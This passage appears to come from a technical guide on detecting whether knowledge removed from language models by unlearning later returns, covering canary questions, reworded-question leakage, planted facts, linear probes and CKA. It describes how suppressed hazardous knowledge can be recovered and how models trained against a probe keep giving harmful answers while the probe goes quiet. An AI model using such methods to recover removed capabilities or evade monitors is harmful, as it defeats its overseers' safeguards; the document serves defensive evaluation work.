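When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the strength of the activation, to the hidden state. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to understand by what they add than by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for an unrelated question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John".

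This approach revealed two main ways of hiding an answer in the unlearned models. The first works like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off. Here, cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the model's internal calculations. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful by letter choice worked this way.

The second way blocks the answer close to the output. It appeared in models that had undergone gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR. NPO penalises the answers in the forget set relative to a reference copy of the model, SimNPO is a simpler version, and TAR trains a model against simulated attacks. In these models the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then get suppressed near the end. Unlearning had strengthened a group of neurons that are active on all text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by hundreds of times with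 TAR.

The researchers tested these explanations by undoing parts of the change. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction along which unlearning had shifted the hidden states on cybersecurity questions. This raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

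Restoring part of the original model can also bring in knowledge, which was the problem with copying whole hidden states in *Representational Inertia*. That is much less likely here because a single direction shared by all the questions cannot hold a separate answer to each. A few dozen neurons also seem too few, since in the companion study, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts. Most of the answers must already have been elsewhere in the model.

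The K-FADE and CUT results also suggest that 14 is an undercount. These models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they were presumably not among the 14. But removing one direction recovered most of the answers. Scoring by answer text finds hidden knowledge that scoring by letter choice misses, but it can also miss some.

A developer can use the gap between the two scores as a warning. If a model scores 25% by letter and 60% by answer text just after removal, it probably still has the knowledge, but something is blocking its use. Later training might only have to weaken that block for many answers to return together.

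### Varying the wording

Changing how a question is asked can also expose knowledge that a standard test misses. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught a 3-billion-parameter model about TOFU's invented authors. They then used four methods to remove what it had learned about two of those authors, who were the subject of 40 questions. One method, AltPO, penalises the old answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

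The researchers first measured Forget Quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model behaves like a reference model on the forget set. A second language model then rewrote every question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Removal method | Forget Quality | Leaks, all eight styles | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, multiple choice |
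|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

The leak rate was 87.5% without any unlearning, so by this measure removal had achieved very little. Fairly direct requests for a factual answer produced leaks about as often as the average style, so elaborate persuasion was mostly unnecessary. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the two measures recording different things. Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test, and 0.999 on 40 questions means only that the test found no difference from the reference model.

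The leak rates are also hard to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues give no rate for a model that never learned about the two authors. Some of that model's replies would also be counted as leaks. The study's leading example is a reply that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. The grader also made mistakes, agreeing with a human on only seven of ten replies. It gave 0.739 to a reply that called the author's parents an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Other replies contained details that nobody could guess, such as an award of the Prix Goncourt, so some of the leakage is real, but it is uncertain how much.

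A developer who varies the wording of the questions should put the same questions to a reference model, use the same grader, and subtract the reference model's leak rate. The developer should also generate the variations once and reuse them at every checkpoint. If another model keeps revising its prompts until one works, each checkpoint gets a different test and the scores are no longer comparable. The developer can save that open-ended search for a few important checkpoints.

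In the study, the questions that leaked most after one removal method were mostly not those that leaked most after another, and the correlations between methods ranged from −0.02 to 0.29. This suggests that shortening the set to questions that have leaked in other models would work badly.

Asking the questions in seven other languages without any special prompting added little, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. The researchers used a different measure for this test, word overlap with a reference answer. The rates were nearly identical for all four removal methods, at 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so they may reflect the measure more than the models.

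### Why a higher output is not yet a return

A model can produce more of something that looks like the removed knowledge without having regained it. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) demonstrates this in a network small enough to calculate by hand. The network receives 16 numbers, each standing for a feature that is usually absent, compresses them into four and tries to reconstruct the original 16. The researchers made two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along one axis of the compressed space. They then kept the compression fixed and trained the output for B to stay near zero.

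The output for B is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input that contains only one of the two features, at strength m,

z = b + q·m if the feature is B, and z = b − q·m if it is A.

Here q is positive, so B still raises its own score. Suppression worked by making the constant b (the bias) strongly negative, so both results fell below zero and the output was 0 either way. For example, if b is −1 and q·m is 0.4, then z is −0.6 for B and −1.4 for A.

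There are two ways to make this output rise again. The first is to ignore the minus sign, which gives 0.6 for B and 1.4 for A, so the output is largest when B is absent. Across 100 such networks, the average AUROC for telling inputs with B from inputs without it was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The second is to restore the old bias. If the old bias were 0, the output would be 0.4 for B and 0 for A. In the experiment, restoring the bias brought back part of the ability to detect B. It raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, and with a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

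The reverse mistake is to conclude that a capability is gone because the output is small. In a version of the network with a smoother output function, suppression reduced the typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the output still separated the cases as well as before. For the same reason, a low probability for the right answer doesn't show that a language model has forgotten it if the wrong answers have even lower probabilities.

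The researchers chose the arrangement of these networks. When the networks learned their own arrangement, restoring the bias brought the AUROC only to 0.658. When suppression could also change the compression, restoring the bias left the AUROC at 0.501. A simple probe could then barely find B in the compressed numbers, though more flexible predictors still found traces. Whether one small change can bring a capability back therefore depends on which weights the removal altered.

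Canary questions should include cases where the removed knowledge would be the wrong answer. Later training might make a model more willing to give specific technical replies, or restore a template such as "The full name of the author is ..." with any name at the end. Either change could raise the probability of both right and wrong answers. Wrong options should therefore sound as specific as the right one. The developer can also ask about other authors and check that the model doesn't answer with the removed name. The capability has returned only if the model gives the name more readily for the right author than for the others.

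### Planting a harmless fact

Real knowledge is awkward to test with because the developer seldom knows which documents taught it, and a model may work out some answers itself. An invented fact avoids both problems. The developer could plant one in the training data, remove it together with the real capability, and ask about it at every checkpoint. Two 2026 studies indicate how to plant such a fact, although they examined how models learn planted material rather than how it returns after removal.

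In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails that ended with a four-digit code. When the original email showed the code, the models learned to copy it and often could not recall it once it was hidden, even after many repetitions. When the original email hid the code, the models had to predict it from the sender's name and the other text, and could learn to recall it reliably. A developer should therefore plant a fact in a form that the model has to predict, or the model will have little memory of it to remove.

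To detect weak traces, the researchers ranked the planted code among all 10,000 possible codes by how probable the model found each one, and calculated

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29, and one ranked hundredth has an exposure of 6.64. A code the model has never seen would have an exposure of about 1 or lower half the time. Comparing the planted code with thousands that nobody planted gives the developer some of the information a reference model would provide. Exposure can rise before the model writes the code, and even a code ranked first may not appear in the output, so the researchers measured exact recall separately.

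The results also depended on when the codes were planted and which other codes were in the data. Codes planted a few times near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than codes planted much more often near the start. In one small model, codes that appeared twice had exposure well above the baseline when the data also included codes that appeared up to 64 times, but exposure stayed at the baseline when every code appeared only twice. A developer should therefore plant several facts, spread them through training much as the real subject is spread, and avoid adding more after the removal. New planted facts could change the readings for the old ones, and that change could look like the removed capability returning.

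A planted code may also be easier to remove permanently than real knowledge. Weak associations did not return in Hu and colleagues' lists of names, and an arbitrary code has few associations to support it. A group of connected invented facts, like the biographies in TOFU, would be a fairer test. If those facts return, the developer has good reason to distrust the removal, but the real capability may have come back even if they don't.

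A developer could also test a data filter by adding an invented fact to documents on the restricted subject before filtering. If the finished model can state the fact, some of those documents got through.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on text to imitate, calls for a different kind of canary because it mainly changes how a model behaves. At Google, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, put a rare marker in some documents and rewarded answers to them that contained an unusual pattern, such as a short series of emoji. For each test set, they trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without. They then calculated

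score = average of [log p(pattern | document with marker) − log p(pattern | same document without marker)].

The subtraction cancels any general increase in emoji, so the score reflects only a response to the marker. With canaries in 1% of the data, the score separated the two groups of models with an AUROC of 0.756. At a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 10% of the models trained without the documents, the score detected 67% of those trained with them (uncertainty range 33% to 77%).

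About a third of the models that had trained on planted material therefore passed as clean, so a developer can expect to miss some returning capabilities after reinforcement learning. A developer with one training run also has no group of 50 clean models for setting a threshold. The developer could instead test the same checkpoint with many unplanted markers, whose scores would show how much the measure varies by chance.

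## Reading hidden states with probes

Canary questions test only what comes out of a model, so they can miss knowledge that it still holds inside. Probes look for that knowledge in the hidden states. The usual kind is the linear probe, which calculates

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and if it is 2, p is 0.88. The developer reads p as the probability that the concept is present. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model.

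### Building a probe

The choice of labels matters most. A probe trained to tell virology text from other text will work on almost any language model, because the words alone identify the subject. It will therefore work equally well whether or not hazardous knowledge has returned. The labels should depend on something the text doesn't contain, such as which of four answers is right or whether a statement about the removed subject is true.

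Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found this problem in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using a task in which a model has to track the changing contents of several boxes. Their probes read the contents first stated in the prompt with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the current contents with only 0% to 29%, so they were mostly reading information already written in the prompt.

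For the remaining steps, a developer can follow *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, using 450 prompts from the XSTest test set. For each prompt, Tsatsos averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens at one layer and rescaled the numbers so that none dominated just by being large. Tsatsos then found w and b with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels.

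XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos kept each family of matching prompts together, trained on seven of the eight families and tested on the eighth. A random split would have put near-copies of the test prompts into the training data. Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the seven training families, because choosing the layer that did best on the test prompts would have inflated the score.

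A developer who monitors many checkpoints should use the same layer and token position for all of them. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Probes for a text's authorship changed little at token positions within the text. At the last position, where the answer forms, probes worked less well after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. Readings at the answer position are therefore more likely to shift for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

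The next step is to check how much of a probe's score comes from the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos trained a classifier on only the characters of each prompt. It reached an AUROC (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.728, while probes on four models reached 0.878 to 0.931. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the hidden states added only 0.03. The test prompts stay the same at every checkpoint, so the developer needs to calculate this baseline only once.

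### Control tasks

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn arbitrary labels without the model representing anything relevant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same design on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

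If a probe scores 85% on the real labels and 80% on the control labels, most of its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that on one grammatical task, linear probes had a larger gap between these two scores than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real labels, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe.

Control labels need to preserve any shortcut the probe might use, so that a control probe can use it too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on those. The real probes' AUROC was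 still higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A developer monitoring a removed subject could shuffle the true and false labels within each topic, so that recognising the topic gives the real probe no advantage over the control.

Testing a probe with shuffled labels does not catch every shortcut it can use. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* trained probes to separate texts that a model had memorised from unmemorised paraphrases. With shuffled labels, accuracy was close to 50%. But when the researchers compared two sets of unmemorised paraphrases, accuracy in the middle layers reached about 70% for GPT-2 Medium and 80% for Mistral-7B. Differences in style explained that part of the score, so only the rest could count as evidence of memorisation. Even a randomly initialised network showed about three fifths of the trained network's average effect, although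 mostly in its early layers.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A developer can use a frozen probe, which keeps the same w and b at every checkpoint, or a refitted probe, which the developer trains again at each checkpoint. Refitting uses the same labelled examples each time, but with the hidden states from the current checkpoint.

A frozen probe can fail because training moves the concept to a different direction. Suppose each hidden state h has two numbers, the concept lies along the first, and the probe's weights are w = (1, 0). If later training moves the concept to the second number, w·h no longer changes with the concept, although the model represents it as clearly as before.

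Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this loss in a 7-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning on coding problems. The prompt assigned tasks to several named items, and the probe had to identify which task belonged to a given item. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe frozen at the start and to 0.792 for one refitted at each checkpoint. About half of the frozen probe's drop in accuracy therefore came from its being out of date. The researchers caution that the rest is not an exact measure of lost information.

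Refitting avoids this problem but can pick up traces that the model doesn't use. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* removed the direction its probe read from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The probe's advantage over the paraphrase comparison at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the memorised texts, and its average probability per token fell by at most about 11%. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal, so the test is not conclusive, but recitation clearly didn't depend much on that direction at that layer.

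A probe can also seem to find hidden knowledge that is already visible in the answer scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers, where Z is 0 if the first is right and 1 if the second is right. The model gives the first answer a score of 0 and the second a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always chooses the first. A probe that reads Z will be right every time the model is wrong, but so will anyone who looks at the second score. On the wrong answers of a late checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the researchers found no detectable advantage for a probe on the final hidden state over a similar classifier given only the scores of the possible answers. A developer who already records those scores for canary questions should check whether a probe adds anything.

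Pushing the hidden state towards the answer a probe has found can test whether the model is able to use what the probe reads. At the last Pythia-1.4B checkpoint, this corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. At an early checkpoint, it corrected 3 of 324. The late result suggests that the rest of the network can respond to the information, but doesn't prove that it normally does.

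It makes sense to run both a frozen probe and a refitted one. The frozen probe should be trained on the original model, because a suppressed capability may return in its old form. If only the refitted probe's accuracy rises, the knowledge may have returned along a new direction in the hidden states. If only the frozen probe's accuracy rises, the hidden states may have moved back towards their old arrangement without becoming more informative.

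### Reusing a probe after the model changes

How long a frozen probe stays accurate depends on the kind of update and the concept. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two models, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, or with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Each case in the table is one combination of model, concept, update, layer and training sample.

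| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three types) | 840 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The information had mostly survived. In a check of 42 cases, refitting the probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

Tsatsos found much smaller losses after seemingly larger changes. The study applied probes trained on four base models to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model that had learned from reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

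Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form equally round clouds of points, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Some of the rotation may have come from movement at right angles to w, and such movement doesn't change a probe's output.

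The two studies also used different methods, with Duan reading the last token at six fixed layers and Tsatsos averaging eight tokens and picking a layer that worked well. Results also varied by concept. Across all of Duan's updates, probes for private personal data showed a large drop in 57.1% of cases, while probes for whether a model should refuse a request did so in 7.9%. Duan suggests that a narrow concept may occupy directions that fine-tuning shifts easily. Some of the fine-tuning had also directly trained the models to handle private data differently. Knowledge of a removed subject is also narrow, and later training may affect it directly, so the result for private data is probably the better guide.

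Duan repaired outdated probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map A from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applying the frozen probe to A·h. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half the loss. The private-data probes returned almost exactly to their old AUROC. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) repaired all nine of its cases in a similar way and found that rotation alone made up only about half of the drift. The prompts used to fit such a map should avoid the removed subject. Otherwise the map could learn to recreate the original model's hidden states for that subject, and the probe would detect knowledge that came from the map.

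### Moving a probe between separately trained models

Filtering makes it harder to reuse a probe, because a filtered model has no original version to take a frozen probe from. The probe has to come from a separately trained model, whose hidden states may represent the same information quite differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' hidden states have the same length.

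Their solution is to describe each example by how similar its hidden states are to those of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Each similarity score then has the same meaning in both models. Probes trained on these scores kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC when moved to another model.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead fitted a rotation between two models' hidden states, using 600 unlabelled sentences. Across 30 pairings of six models, probes for properties of the prompt kept between 94% and 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. More flexible maps matched the sentences' hidden states more closely than the rotation did, but the probes worked less well with these maps because they shrank some directions more than others and so distorted the ones the probes relied on. A close fit between two models' hidden states therefore doesn't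 guarantee that a probe will work, so the developer should test the map with labelled examples of a concept that both models are known to represent.

The simplest probes, called mean-shift probes, also transferred best to other models. A mean-shift probe sets w to the average hidden state of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. On questions about common misconceptions, switching to this method lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the model the probe was trained on, but raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 on other models.

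Probes transferred less well when the labels described the model's own behaviour. When probes predicted whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean-shift probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes. This is partly because different models change their answers on different prompts, so the correct labels depend on the model. Successive checkpoints can differ in the same way. Factual labels avoid this problem because the truth of a statement about a virus, for example, does not depend on the model's behaviour.

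A low reading from a transferred probe is poor evidence that knowledge is absent. When Bakker and Louizos transferred probes to GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem, the probes reached an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with about 0.78 for probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself. A developer should therefore also fit a new probe to the filtered model.

### Training against a probe

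Developers sometimes use a probe's score as a training signal, which can make the probe useless for monitoring. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. When the probe stayed frozen, it soon stopped detecting harmful content, but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment with probes for dishonesty, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

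New probes trained on the finished models could still detect both concepts. For harmful content, their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before fine-tuning. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it also means that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while a refitted probe's AUROC barely changes. The probes were classifying text given to the model, and a model may need to recognise harmful content to avoid producing it.

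Training against a probe can also reverse its predictions. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* describes a removal method that makes memorised and ordinary text look alike in the direction the probe reads. After this training, a new probe on the last layer of Pythia-70M put every test example in the wrong class. The probe still separated the two kinds of text, since reversing each answer gives 100% accuracy, but its score of 0% looks like perfect removal. The researchers therefore report the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy.

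This correction also raises the score of a useless probe. With seven test groups, guessing would average 0.656 instead of 0.5, so the developer has to compare the corrected score with scores from shuffled labels. A developer who trains against a probe, during the removal or later, should keep a second probe out of training for monitoring.

### A probe that never went quiet

A probe can detect a capability's return only if its reading fell when the capability was removed. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the reading often did not fall. The researchers trained a small network to complete a planted sentence with a secret, then tried five published unlearning methods. Four of them stopped the network from producing the secret, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100% after all five. This score is weaker evidence than it looks because the network held only one secret, so the researchers could not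 use a second one to test whether the probe recognised memorisation in general.

A version with nine secrets is a better test, because the researchers could train the probe on eight and test it on the ninth. They tried MEMIT, which edits the weights that store an association, and distillation, which trains the network to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets.

| Network | Probability of the secrets | Best probe accuracy |
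|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| After MEMIT | 0.00008 | 1.000 |
| After distillation | 0.00003 | 0.922 |
| Clean network | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

The probe could give a much lower reading, as it did on the clean network. The distilled network behaved almost like the clean one, but its hidden states still resembled those of the network before removal. The distilled network had started from the old weights, unlike Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, whose weights were entirely different.

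A constant probe reading of 100% is also little help in judging the risk of return. The secret came back within one to three steps when the researchers trained on it, whichever part of the network they had edited, but it did not come back when they trained on background text. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the probe. The differences in recovery time between edits mean little, because the researchers list two steps even for the unedited network and give no figure for a network that never had the secret. When trained on background text, a randomly initialised network also failed to produce the secret (the secret's probability stayed below 0.016), while the unedited network gave it a probability of 0.99998 after the first step.

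The probe's accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers set the input vectors for the secret's tokens to zero, which also made the secret over 100,000 times less probable. That edit stops the network from taking in those tokens at all, so it is a poor guide to removing a whole subject.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer an explanation for such persistent readings. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. At first, about half of the choices in the models' output followed the rules missing from the new data, but that share soon fell to nearly zero. But the hidden states continued to represent the missing rules as equivalent to the remaining ones, and this changed only after orders of magnitude more training.

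For most of that time, the models could still interpret a missing rule in their input and predict what came next. The training did not specifically penalise this ability, and random variation in the weight updates slowly eroded it. The time to suppress the output was proportional to 1/(learning rate), and the time to lose the representation was proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first and quadruple the second. The researchers saw a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Short unlearning runs may therefore end long before the hidden states have changed much, although methods such as RMU alter the hidden states directly.

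### When a probe can detect a return

A developer should therefore measure the probe's performance before and after the removal and use the difference to decide whether to keep using the probe. The recovered fraction, R, also works for probe readings. If a refitted probe's AUROC was 0.90 on the original model, 0.60 after removal and 0.75 now, then R = (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.5. If the removal lowered the AUROC only to 0.88, normal variation between training samples could hide a return or be mistaken for one.

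Probes are promising after RMU, because Li and colleagues' probes for the right WMDP answers did only slightly better than chance after it. They are also promising after data filtering, provided they read specific facts that the filtered model never learned. They are less likely to help after gradient ascent or NPO. In the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, these methods seemed to block the right answer only near the output, so a probe in the middle layers would probably have read it even before the capability returned.

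Even where the probe's reading did fall, a later rise needs to be checked against a second probe trained on the adjacent set, as a canary score does. A planted fact may be a poor substitute for real knowledge here, because in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe trained on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised during pretraining did no better, or barely better, than chance on a sentence added by fine-tuning.

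None of these studies followed a probe while ordinary training brought a removed capability back to a language model, so it is unclear how much earlier a probe would detect the return than a canary question would. The developer can test this for a particular removal by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forget set, saving checkpoints every few steps, and noting whether the probe score or the canary score rises first.

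## Measuring how similar two checkpoints are inside

To measure representation similarity, the developer runs the same forget-set passages through the original model and the current checkpoint and compares the hidden states at one layer. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples. If the similarity score rises from one checkpoint to the next, the removed capability may be returning.

Text from the retain set is the control. Later training changes the hidden states for all kinds of text, and repeating some of the old training data could make the whole model more like its earlier state. Suppose that just after removal, similarity to the original model is 0.70 on the forget set and 0.98 on the retain set, and some months later the scores are 0.85 and 0.97. Similarity has risen only on the forget set, which is a reason to test the checkpoint more closely. The comparison should also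 include the adjacent set, as with canary questions.

The method works best when the capability was removed from a finished model. If the developer instead filtered the training data, they can compare the model only with a separately trained unfiltered one, which will differ from it for many reasons unrelated to the removed subject.

### Linear CKA

The most common score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the two checkpoints, with one row per input and one column per number in the hidden state. After subtracting each column's average,

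CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It depends only on how the inputs lie relative to one another, so rotating all the hidden states together, or doubling them, leaves it at 1. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, proves these properties and cites them as reasons to trust CKA. These properties are useful for monitoring because a rotation can make a frozen probe fail even when the model has lost nothing.

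CKA can also overlook the loss of an entire direction. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in 100 independent directions, and removal deletes the one that carried the hazardous knowledge. In suitable units, XᵀX is a table with 100 ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and YᵀY and YᵀX each have 99 ones. Then

CKA = 99 / (√100 · √99) = 0.995.

If later training restored the direction completely, CKA would rise only from 0.995 to 1.

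When the directions have unequal variances, CKA after deleting one is √(1 − v²/V), where v is the variance of the deleted direction and V is the sum of the squared variances of all the directions. If the deleted direction had a tenth of the variance of each of the other 99, CKA would be 0.99995. Deleting the direction with the most variance can lower CKA much further. *Geometric Stability* (2026) did this with artificial data whose variances fell off steeply, and CKA dropped to 0.273. CKA therefore depends mostly on whatever varies most in the hidden states, and specialised knowledge may account for little of that variation.

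CKA also doesn't change in proportion to how much of the removal has been undone. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a bound in which the gap between CKA and 1 grows with the square of a small change in the hidden states. If removal lowered CKA to 0.96 and later training undid half of the change, the gap would shrink from 0.04 to about 0.01. A recovered fraction calculated from CKA would then be about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

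### How reliable the score is

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that matter. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (independent directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They also trained probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the hidden states before and after it differed more than those of two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

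By that standard, CKA did not register the damage until 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of hidden states to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain. It registered the damage earlier, when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy had fallen to 70%. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces CKA's later detection to an extra squaring step, which gives the largest components even more weight.

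These thresholds are probably too pessimistic for monitoring, because two checkpoints of one model share most of their training history and should normally differ much less than two models trained from scratch. A developer can measure the normal variation by training two copies of the post-removal model on the same harmless data in different orders and comparing them.

CKA tracked differences in probe accuracy slightly more closely than Procrustes did across layers at different depths. None of the measures Ding and colleagues tried was much use for predicting how much trained models would differ on two sets of unusual test questions. A later comparison, *From Layers to Networks* (2026), used the *ReSi* (2024) benchmark, which covers 14 network designs and seven datasets, and concluded that the performance of such measures depends heavily on the task. It therefore makes sense to record both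 CKA and the Procrustes distance.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving part of the data far enough in one direction can sharply lower the score, even when the same linear classifier still separates the classes perfectly. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over 100 directions, moving just one typical input very far away would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.001. Davari and colleagues also trained networks to have high or low CKA scores with little change in their outputs, so a developer who uses CKA as a training target should not also use it as a monitor.

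Outliers can hide changes as well. If the same few inputs produce extreme hidden states in both checkpoints, they dominate both tables and keep CKA high even if the hidden states for other inputs change. A simple precaution is to recalculate CKA without those inputs. Random variation is harder to exclude, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

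CKA also drifts towards 1, even for unrelated data, when hidden states contain more numbers than there are inputs, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, the score is roughly d / (n + d), with n inputs and d numbers per hidden state. The 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP would give 0.76 with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common length in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the inflation would be smaller, but a developer with a short question list should still use the debiased version of CKA that the paper describes. In an image study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA became stable at about 10,000 pictures. *Do Wide and Deep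 Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) gives a method for processing that many inputs in batches, so a developer doesn't have to hold all the hidden states in memory at once.

### Internal signs that unlearning can be reversed

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied CKA and three other measures to unlearned language models, then retrained the models to see whether the knowledge came back. In one set of experiments, they removed a single batch of paper abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. CKA with the original model stayed close to 1 at every layer, even on inputs from the forget set. One pass of retraining on the forget set often restored most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to about 77% for two of the six methods tested.

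The high CKA was a reasonable sign that the removal was shallow. But because CKA was already high after the removal, it could not detect the capability's later return, and a probe whose reading never fell would have the same problem.

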